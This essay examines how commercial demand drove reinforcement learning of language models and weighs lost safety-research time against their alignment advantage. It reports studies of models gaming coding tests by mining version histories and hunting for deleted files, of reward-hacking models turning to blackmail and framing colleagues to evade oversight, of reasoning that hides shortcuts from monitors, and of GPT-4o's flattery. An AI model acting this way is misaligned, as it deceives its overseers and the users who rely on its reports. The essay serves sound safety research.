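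Few companies publish the cost of their RL, but the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi did. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls RL "the central training paradigm" for improving large models. In each step of Xiaomi's RL, the model tried 1,568 tasks 16 times each, making about 25,000 attempts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of two models, and that model's score on a test of coding agents rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its Composer 2.5 on another company's open model. It reports that additional training and RL together used 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, so the share for RL alone is smaller.

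### What customers have to do with it

Commercial pressure affected how fast RL grew and what labs used it for. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have made GPT-5 better by applying the new methods to a bigger model, but that this would have taken too long. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI risked losing revenue. OpenAI therefore trained a smaller model with as much RL as it could and released it in August 2025.

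Demand is also changing the tasks that models practise. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on descriptions of the market from 18 people at labs and at companies that build RL tasks. An environment is a practice task with its surrounding software and a way to score the result. Mathematics and coding came first, but the big growth since then has been in office work such as updating sales records, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. Labs train models on this work because companies will pay for it. These tasks are harder to score than mathematics problems.

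In the same interviews, people named reward hacking as a top concern. A model reward hacks when it gets a high reward without doing what the developers intended, as R1-Zero did with its empty file.

### Models that game their tests

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 cases in which an AI agent had passed a test. They counted a pass as gaming only if the records showed that the agent had knowingly exploited a weakness and that this had affected, or was meant to affect, its score. The most common weakness was access to the project's version history, which sometimes contained the correct answer. The table shows their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents repair real software.

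| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with confirmed gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that newer models were more willing to cheat, because more capable models also find more ways to cheat. The fall is harder to explain by capability. Anthropic and OpenAI may have changed their training, but Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to version histories and the internet, so differences in the setup may account for some of the fall. The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that were easy to exploit, but this matters little for Fable, because the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both versions passed.

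*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) is less encouraging. It tested models, though none of OpenAI's, on hard new problems after closing the obvious loopholes. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the version history, then tried to recover deleted files, and then searched the whole computer for a newer copy of the program. The two studies are compatible, because Luo and colleagues looked only at tasks that the models had passed, so a model that tried to cheat and failed would not appear in their figures.

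*Coding or Cheating?* attributes the habit to RL environments that leaked the answer. Its evidence is indirect, since outsiders can't inspect the training, but *Avalon-M1* (2026) supports the explanation. Its developers had audited their environments beforehand, but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during a single training run. One widely available collection let models see the correct repair in the version history, a shortcut that models later looked for in tests.

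When Thaman removed easy shortcuts from the environments, the rate of gaming fell by 88% and the models completed just as many tasks. But models that had almost never cheated did so more often on harder versions of the tasks, so good behaviour on easy tasks may not last when honest work becomes difficult.

It is also unclear how widely the habit of cheating spreads from one task to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one simple exercise also cheated on two unrelated sets of programming problems, though less on the harder set. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found across 21 games that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict whether it would cheat in another. A company that finds no cheating on its coding tests therefore can't assume that the model won't cheat on spreadsheet tasks.

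### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model that cheats on programming tests is a poor product, but the larger worry is that cheating teaches it something more general. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this on Llama 3.3, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected answers were wrong, and told the model some ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. After only 24 steps of reinforcement learning, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

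Jose and Stastny then put these models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misaligned thoughts. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to give its AI more influence. The models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse across the tests than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

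A small change to the instructions prevented most of this. When the training prompt stated that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This is probably because the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, so rewarding it for cheating also makes it less trustworthy in general, unless the prompt breaks that association.

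The remedy has limits. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model the same idea before RL, by training it on 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after RL it behaved worse than the models not trained on the documents, so what it said about its values was a bad guide to how later training would change it.

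Jose and Stastny mention that another research group found no benefit from changing the prompt. Their own experiment was also extreme, since they made every task exploitable and hinted at how to cheat. A lab that mixes a few faulty environments into thousands of good ones would probably see a weaker effect. But the lab would also be training a much more capable model for much longer.

### Reasoning that no longer matches the behaviour

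RL can make reasoning less useful to a monitor even if nobody rewards the model for hiding anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks. Each task had a correct reward and a faulty one:

- **Word limit.** The prompt asked for an answer within a word limit, but the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it.
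- **Judging.** The model scored two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini.
- **Programming.** The prompt asked for a correct program, and the faulty reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

Models did the wrong thing 5% of the time on average with the correct rewards and 87% of the time with the faulty ones. Another AI reading their reasoning noticed only 18% of the cases with faulty rewards. On the first task, some models wrote three times as much as the prompt allowed while reasoning about how to stay within the limit.

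This seems to conflict with Thaman's finding that models usually explain their shortcuts, but the tasks were different. An agent that finds an answer in a hidden file has to decide what to do with it, so it writes about what it found. Writing too much takes no planning, and a model can learn to do it automatically. Monitoring should therefore work better for complicated schemes than for simple bad habits. This is somewhat reassuring because Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst harms to require a lot of reasoning, but a bias towards one company's products could do damage without any.

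Two recent studies suggest that developers can repair some of the loss. Yan and Hewitt had an AI look at which answers had earned high rewards and guess what the reward favoured. They then put this description into the prompt during training. The models began to mention the faulty reward in their reasoning, and monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that increases the mutual information between the reasoning $c$ and the output $o$:

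$$I(c;o) = H(o) - H(o\mid c)$$

Here $H(o)$ is the uncertainty about what the model will do, and $H(o\mid c)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading its reasoning. The difference is zero if the reasoning is unrelated to the output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this method restored most or all of the lost information. Nobody has yet shown that either method works on a frontier model after months of commercial RL.

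Strange reasoning is not always hard to monitor. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* quotes o3 as writing "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions", and suggests that OpenAI may have punished the model for reasoning that looked bad. Commenters thought this unlikely, because OpenAI had publicly warned against doing so. One added that, in a comparison of several models, o3's reasoning revealed more about its behaviour than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tidy prose did. The models that wrote calmly about word limits while ignoring them also show that readable reasoning can be a poor guide to behaviour.

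### Training on users' approval

In April 2025 a commercial signal directly damaged a model's alignment. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. It trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, including for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

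An invented example shows how user approval, though a useful signal, can push a model towards flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user approval gives them 5 and 9. If approval has weight $w$ in the total and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the honest answer scores $8-3w$ and the flattering one $6+3w$. The honest answer scores higher as long as $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main reward hasn't changed.

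Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI went ahead because of those users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the old version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

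The reward in this case came from people's opinions, as in the RLHF that had made InstructGPT easier to control, rather than from performance on long tasks. But OpenAI's contractors had judged answers carefully against instructions, whereas ChatGPT's users were reacting to answers about their own lives. Users' approval is easy to collect on this scale and is a good indicator of whether they will keep using a product, so companies have a strong reason to train on it. OpenAI caught the flattery within days because it was obvious. A milder version might have raised users' ratings for months without anyone objecting. OpenAI later said it would test for flattery before each release and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users liked the model.

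### Whether RL was coming anyway

Commercial demand may be less responsible for the shift toward RL than it appears, because high capability may require RL. Imitation works best where people have left good examples, and there are none for proofs or programs beyond human ability. RL took AlphaStar, which was not a commercial product, from good amateur play to Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more RL lets language models do tasks they could not do before, however long they had to think. A lab that wanted AGI but had no customers would have discovered this too.

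Such a lab would probably have started with mathematics and programming, as the real ones did. It would have had less reason to move so quickly to office work with unreliable scoring, or to train on users' approval at all. It could also have waited to train until its environments were sound. Commercial demand probably made large-scale RL happen sooner and made it messier, but did not cause it. A slower market would therefore not have kept labs relying on imitation indefinitely, and some kinds of regulation would not have either. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a legal limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of RL, despite its problems for alignment.

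Paul Christiano has a different objection. He doubts that imitation is safer than RL if the resulting systems are equally useful. There is a good case for this. A customer who gives an agent a week-long project wants it to notice obstacles and get around them. A model that learned to do this by copying skilled people would be pursuing an outcome, as a model trained with RL would, and could pursue the wrong one. On this view, early chatbots were safe mainly because they couldn't do much.

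Testing this would require two equally able models, one trained by imitation and the other by RL. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closest, but he did not match them for usefulness. The test is also getting harder because labs increasingly train models to imitate other models. Xiaomi trained its models on records of agents at work before RL, and afterwards trained a small model on the large one's output. A model trained on another's output can pick up habits the other learned through RL, by imitation alone.

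### How much of the advantage survives

Language models learn first from human text, and even heavy RL adds little to what they know. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why. In pretraining, a model learns something from every word. In RL, an agent may write a million words or word fragments during a long task and then find out only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. For the same computation, RL on such tasks provides about a millionth as much information as pretraining, so it seems unlikely to replace most of what a model knows about people.

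But a small amount of information can change what a model does with its knowledge. Jose and Stastny needed only 24 steps to make a well-behaved model consider blackmail more often. One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* thinks a model's original values already don't reliably survive RL, and that this will get worse as labs use more of it. A model's knowledge seems much more likely to survive training than its good behaviour. Developers are still better off than they would have been with AlphaZero, because they can describe what they want in words and sometimes repair bad training with a sentence in the prompt.

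Customers also give labs a reason to fix some of the damage. A company that pays for working software soon notices if an agent has only made the tests pass, which may be why gaming fell so sharply in the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Few customers would notice if a model's reasoning became a worse guide to its behaviour, so labs have to check for that themselves, and the work brings in no extra sales.

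## Whether the cost cancels the alignment advantage

Language models keep part of their alignment advantage even after heavy RL, but chatbots' commercial success has left alignment researchers with less time and put pressure on labs to hurry. Whether this harm outweighs the advantage depends on what would have happened without that success, and people who disagree about this are often assuming different alternatives.

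### Three other histories

If text prediction had never worked well, labs would have kept training agents in games and simulations. AGI would probably have come later, because the agents would have had to learn by trial and error what language models learn from a trillion words. People who call language models good luck are usually comparing them with this alternative. Compared with it, the actual world gains the whole alignment advantage but loses any extra years the agents would have taken, and nobody knows how many that would have been. Ord mentions a further gain, which is that language models don't have to be agents. A lab might therefore build an aligned AGI that isn't an agent and use it to help make agents safe. Governments could also ban advanced agents and still let people benefit from other advanced AI.

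If labs had developed language models but never sold them, the world would still have the alignment advantage, so that advantage doesn't count in favor of commercial success in this comparison. Compared with that world, the actual one has lost time, probably between several months and two years so far, and its labs are somewhat less cautious. Commercial success therefore looks bad here unless the other benefits of selling the models were large.

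This second history probably could not have lasted, though. Developers can explain to a model how it should behave because it has learned about people from their writing, and the same knowledge lets it draft a letter that someone will pay for. A language model with no appeal to customers would probably have known too little about people to be easier to align. So every lab with a good model would have had to hold back a product that people wanted. Anthropic held back Claude for less than a year, and much of the benefit of waiting disappeared when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

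In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano similarly calls it unrealistic and "deeply unstable" to hope that nobody will use a method such as RLHF because nobody has thought of it. He also compares deliberately keeping AI less useful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in order to make taxes more painful and turn the public against them.

Labs could also have sold language models under an agreed limit on how fast anyone developed stronger ones. This would have kept the alignment advantage and the customers while adding extra time. Of the alternatives, it improves most on what actually happened, but it would also have needed the most cooperation.

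| Alternative | What the actual world gained | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained agents, arriving later | AI that starts out knowing a lot about people | An unknown number of years |
| Language models developed but not sold | Useful products, users who find faults, public attention | Several months to two years, and some caution |
| Language models sold under a speed limit | Better models sooner | Time, especially with the strongest models |

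Only the comparison with reward-trained agents sets the alignment advantage against the lost time, so the rest of the calculation concerns that one.

### Putting time and safety in the same units

A year of research and an easier alignment problem are hard to compare directly. The model behind Gan's papers on AI racing gives a way to do it, by expressing both as changes in the risk of catastrophe. It covers the period from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, which lasts 18 months at full speed. At any moment $t$ in that period there is a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, given that none has happened yet:

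$$\lambda(t) = \big[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and $\dot F$ is its rate of increase. Keeping a model that capable in use for a month carries a danger $h(F)$. Training a stronger model adds a separate danger, $k(F)$, for each unit of capability gained. Both dangers shrink as the stock of safety knowledge, $S$, grows.

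Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard of 1% a month, for example, adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%.

A lab that spends its usual 5% of compute on safety research adds about 0.086 to $S$ each month, or 1.03 a year. Since $e^{-1.03}$ is about 0.36, a year of research cuts every later hazard by nearly two thirds. Quadrupling the share of compute devoted to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of that share.

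Some of the model's assumptions matter a great deal when the question is lost time:

- A month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens.
- Knowledge never goes out of date, so what researchers learn from one model protects equally well against all later ones.
- The danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives the figure of 0.086, which nobody has measured, from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group whose forecasts moved sharply in November. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI development goes ahead at full speed. It thought this would fall to about 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce the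 chance of catastrophe by that much.

Both judgements come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project put together in most of a week and did not consider polished. If the project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, then by the same equation a year of research would multiply the hazard by about 0.64 rather than 0.36.

### A break-even calculation

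Gan does not apply the model to chatbots, so the break-even figures below are not Gan's. They illustrate how the trade works and are not a forecast. Suppose that building AI from language models divides the hazard by $A$ at every moment, compared with building it from reward-trained agents. Suppose also that commercial success costs $t$ months of safety research and changes nothing else. Safety knowledge is then lower by $0.086t$ at every later moment, so the cumulative hazard changes by a factor of

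$$\frac{e^{0.086t}}{A}$$

The lost time exactly cancels the advantage when this equals 1, which happens at

$$t = \frac{\ln A}{0.086}$$

The highest figures that Christiano and Habryka gave for the effect of ChatGPT's release were a loss of 4 weeks, which raises the hazard by about 8%, and a loss of 16 weeks, which raises it by about 37%. Neither comes close to cancelling even a twofold advantage, which would take a loss of about 8 months. Cancelling a threefold advantage would take about 13 months, and a tenfold one about 27. The loss from chatbots' success as a whole may be up to two years, which could cancel quite a large advantage.

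But the 0.086 figure applies to research done in the last 18 months or so before AI surpasses human scientists. Much of the time lost to chatbots came earlier, when models were weaker. If a year of research at that stage is worth only a tenth as much, losing 4 weeks raises the hazard by less than 1%, and losing 16 weeks raises it by about 3%. Cancelling a threefold advantage would then take more than ten years of lost research.

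The table converts these hazards into probabilities. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe with reward-trained agents, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.39. A threefold advantage cuts the hazard to 0.46, which is a 37% chance of catastrophe.

| Research time lost | Hazard at Gan's rate | Chance of catastrophe | Hazard at a tenth of the rate | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 37% | unchanged | 37% |
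| 4 weeks | × 1.08 | 39% | × 1.01 | 37% |
| 16 weeks | × 1.37 | 47% | × 1.03 | 38% |
| 7 months | × 1.8 | 57% | × 1.06 | 39% |
| 12.8 months | × 3 | 75% | × 1.12 | 40% |
| 24 months | × 7.9 | 97% | × 1.23 | 43% |

If chatbots took away two years of research, language models are either much worse than the agents would have been (97% against 75%) or much better (43% against 75%), depending only on how much that research would have helped.

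Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5–10% for very bad outcomes. A lower starting risk would change the probabilities but not the break-even time, because the break-even time compares two hazards. If the agents carried a 25% risk, a threefold advantage would bring it down to 9%, and losing two years would then raise it to 53% at Gan's rate or 11% at a tenth of that rate.

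The size of the advantage is just as uncertain as the value of a year. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closest to measuring it. The model trained with RL took shortcuts 23 times as often as the other, but a shortcut in an office task is much less serious than a catastrophe. If Christiano is right that equally useful models differ little in safety, $A$ is close to 1 and almost any lost time is a net loss, although he also thinks ChatGPT's release took away very little time.

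Labs may also respond to a safety advantage by going faster, which cancels part of it. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If three racing labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each lab now has less reason to hold back, so they raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across several such tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The actual alignment advantage of language models may have shrunk in the same way, since a lab that finds its models fairly well behaved has less reason to slow down.

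### Whether early research is worth much

Christiano discounts early research partly because of his own experience. When he worked on RLHF at OpenAI, he wanted to build more ambitious methods on top of it, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and methods in which AI helps a person divide a hard question into easier parts. He expected these to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Much of the follow-up work started to succeed only with later models. He accepts that this is a good argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something else.

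Researchers also can't study some problems until models are capable enough to have them. A weak model, for example, can't convincingly pretend to share its developers' goals during training in order to pursue others later. Christiano thinks it will take experiments to find out whether models will do this despite simple precautions. He also writes that bringing something like ChatGPT's public impact forward by a week did not do major harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk was going on each week in 2018.

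Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks this way of counting leaves out the scarcest resource, which is time for research that has to happen in sequence. Some research goes faster with more people, since a thousand researchers can watch how a thousand models behave at once. Other research can't be sped up this way because each step needs concepts from the one before. Soares doubts that a crowd could have produced general relativity in a few months. He thinks fields often move forward only when a new generation grows up with the old ideas and sees what is wrong with them.

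In his example, alignment needs 25 years of work that extra people can't speed up, and AGI is 26 years away. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives a year before that work is finished, even if the project also gets 900 researcher-years of other work done.

One reply is that the best scientists will turn to alignment once they have a misaligned AI to study, so the last few years will contain far more research than all the earlier years combined. Soares doubts that there will be many such years, since several labs are likely to make the same discoveries and secrets tend to leak. Even if he is wrong, he thinks five years with many researchers at work is too short for a field to rebuild its basic ideas several times.

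On this view, the break-even formula misrepresents how harm depends on lost time. In Gan's model every lost month raises the hazard by about 9%, whereas in Soares's example all the harm comes from losing the second year. The effect of chatbots therefore depends heavily on the actual dates. If AGI would have arrived around 2030 even without chatbots, a 25-year chain that began in 2015 would have been too late anyway, so the lost time made no difference. Chatbots did decisive harm only if the chain would have ended after AGI arrives but before it would have arrived without them.

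Which of them is right depends on what kind of work alignment needs. Many of the recent experiments on reward hacking and readable reasoning fit Christiano's view, because small teams did them quickly and needed fairly capable models, but they don't show that this kind of work is enough. AI may also make the distinction matter less. Dario Amodei, whom Gan cites, thinks researchers get much more safety work done with current models than they could with earlier ones. If a model can do in a day a step that would take a person a month, it also speeds up work that has to be done one step at a time, provided that researchers can tell whether its answer is right.

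Gan's own tests suggest caution about dismissing early safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab pauses once for 12 months of safety research and chooses when to start. The table shows the results if stronger models make the research up to three times as productive, and if half of the early knowledge goes out of date by the end of the period.

| Safety research at the end of the period | Early knowledge that lasts | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
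|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | all | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Three times as productive | all | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| As productive as at the start | half | 2.1 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Three times as productive | half | 9.2 | 45 points | 48 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes apply, and then by three points. Early knowledge protects against everything that follows, which makes up for much of early research's lower productivity. With both changes, a month of research at the start does about a sixth as much to protect against the final model as a month at the end, a milder discount than one to a tenth. But the test covers only 18 months, in which even the weakest model can already automate engineering, so research on GPT-3 may well warrant a harsher discount.

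The effect on alignment also depends on which stage of AI development chatbots shortened. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months later, researchers would mostly have had a few more months with models of that generation, and Christiano values such early time least. If compute had instead grown half as fast throughout, each stage would have lasted about twice as long, including the last one before AGI. Researchers would then have had more time with nearly dangerous systems, unless a later rush of investment or AI's own contribution to research had sped up that stage anyway.

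Discounting lost time to a tenth therefore fits the launch of ChatGPT better than it fits the boom as a whole. Suppose the boom shortens timelines by two years, with one early year counted at a tenth and one late year counted in full. The loss then counts as 13.2 months and multiplies the hazard by about 3.1, just enough to cancel a threefold alignment advantage.

The boom also brought new people and money into safety research, which the calculation leaves out. If researchers learn 1.5 times as fast because of it, they learn as much in four years as they otherwise would have in six. In Gan's model, that would fully make up for losing two years. Soares would object that this only helps with work that can be divided among more people.

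### Selling under a speed limit

A limit on the speed of AI development would not have required companies to stop selling chatbots. In Gan's model, serving customers uses chips but doesn't make the next AI system more capable. The effect of a limit depends heavily on what labs do with the chips they take away from capability research. Gan finds that if all labs follow a common rule that delays the end of the period by at most 12 months, and keep safety research at 5% of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. If a lab instead pauses for the same 12 months at the start and moves the freed chips to safety research, the chance falls to 15%.

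The extra safety work would leave customers with less service. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a lab that takes the chips for this work from serving customers rather than from capability research. If customers give up about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and the lab does more of the extra work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% and no model is delayed. But according to one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving customers. Gan finds that at that level, customers lose less if the lab takes the chips from capability research.

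These results assume that computing power grows regardless of sales, although sales and the expectation of more sales fund that growth. A limit that made investors expect smaller profits would also slow data centre construction. That would lengthen the delay but leave less computing power for safety research.

Foreign competition is the harder problem. Without a foreign rival, the labs would do best to cut capability research to 0.06% of compute. In Gan's two-country model, if they did so, a follower that started six months behind and kept going would overtake them after about 13.6 months. If both countries pause for a year and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 80% if both race. A two-year pause lowers it to 7%.

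Those figures apply if the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the final level, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches the final level too, the two-year pause leaves a 79% chance. In the model, therefore, even a well-kept agreement does little if one country's safety research lags and nothing protects the world from its AI.

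The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit of this kind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause. A month later the group suggested that America might adopt the rules alone and then try to extend them to other countries. It argued that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

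The speed limit is the least realistic of the three alternatives as a description of what could have happened in 2022. Few governments were worried about language models then, and nobody had the tools to inspect data centres for compliance. Much of the later interest in such limits came from people seeing what the models could do, and most of them saw it because companies were selling the models.

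### Public attention and government action

Ord considers this attention the main benefit of the period. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, warned publicly about the technology they had helped create, then joined many other experts in stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of frontier AI, and Britain held an international summit where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

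Governments would probably have moved more slowly without products that anyone could try. The American export controls that came before ChatGPT were meant to hold back China rather than to make AI safer. If labs had kept their language models private, the public might not have learned how capable AI was until it was much closer to being dangerous.

Commercial success also gave large companies a reason to resist regulation. In early 2023, Habryka thought AI would be much harder to regulate with Microsoft and Google both investing heavily in it, and he considered both companies much less careful than the labs. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome costly rules, because smaller rivals struggle to comply with them. Sudden advances in AI art and chatbots might also frighten ordinary people into supporting regulation.

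Both turned out to be partly right, since AI companies have called for a slowdown and also lobbied against new rules. The attention has produced reports, institutes and tests, but it hasn't yet recovered any of the time lost to the boom, as it would have to do to offset the cost in Gan's terms.

### Good and bad luck together

In February 2024, Ord said that "the overall picture is mixed". He thought the shift to language models had had quite mixed effects, the racing was bad and the improvement in governance was good. In his book, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10. Four years after publication, he said that the risk had not moved far and that its overall direction was unclear.

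He didn't say how much weight each of the three changes should get, so his verdict doesn't settle whether the cost cancels the advantage. He also reached it before large-scale RL and before AI began to do a substantial share of the labs' research, and both developments have weakened his case for the advantage. The race has also intensified, though governments and the labs' own staff now talk openly about slowing it.

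In a later online discussion, one commenter accepted that language models suit alignment but thought this good luck was matched by bad luck in the circumstances of the push for AGI. The commenter wrote that even if alignment is easy, developers who move at breakneck speed and put capability first are likely to get it wrong.

Another participant doubted that the luck had been so bad, since a few years earlier it would have been welcome news that the major labs would know about the danger and try to reduce it. The participant argued that profits were a stronger motive than people had imagined only because AI had improved slowly enough for companies to sell each version, and that slow improvement is good for safety. A further reply agreed, but said the bad luck was that neural networks are hard to understand, superhuman AI may be fairly easy to train, and many people find the danger implausible.

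The point about gradual progress is strong. If AI had gone from useless to superhuman in a single step, there would have been no years in which to sell weaker models or study them. But past gradual progress doesn't guarantee that future progress will be gradual, especially when sales of those models pay for faster development.
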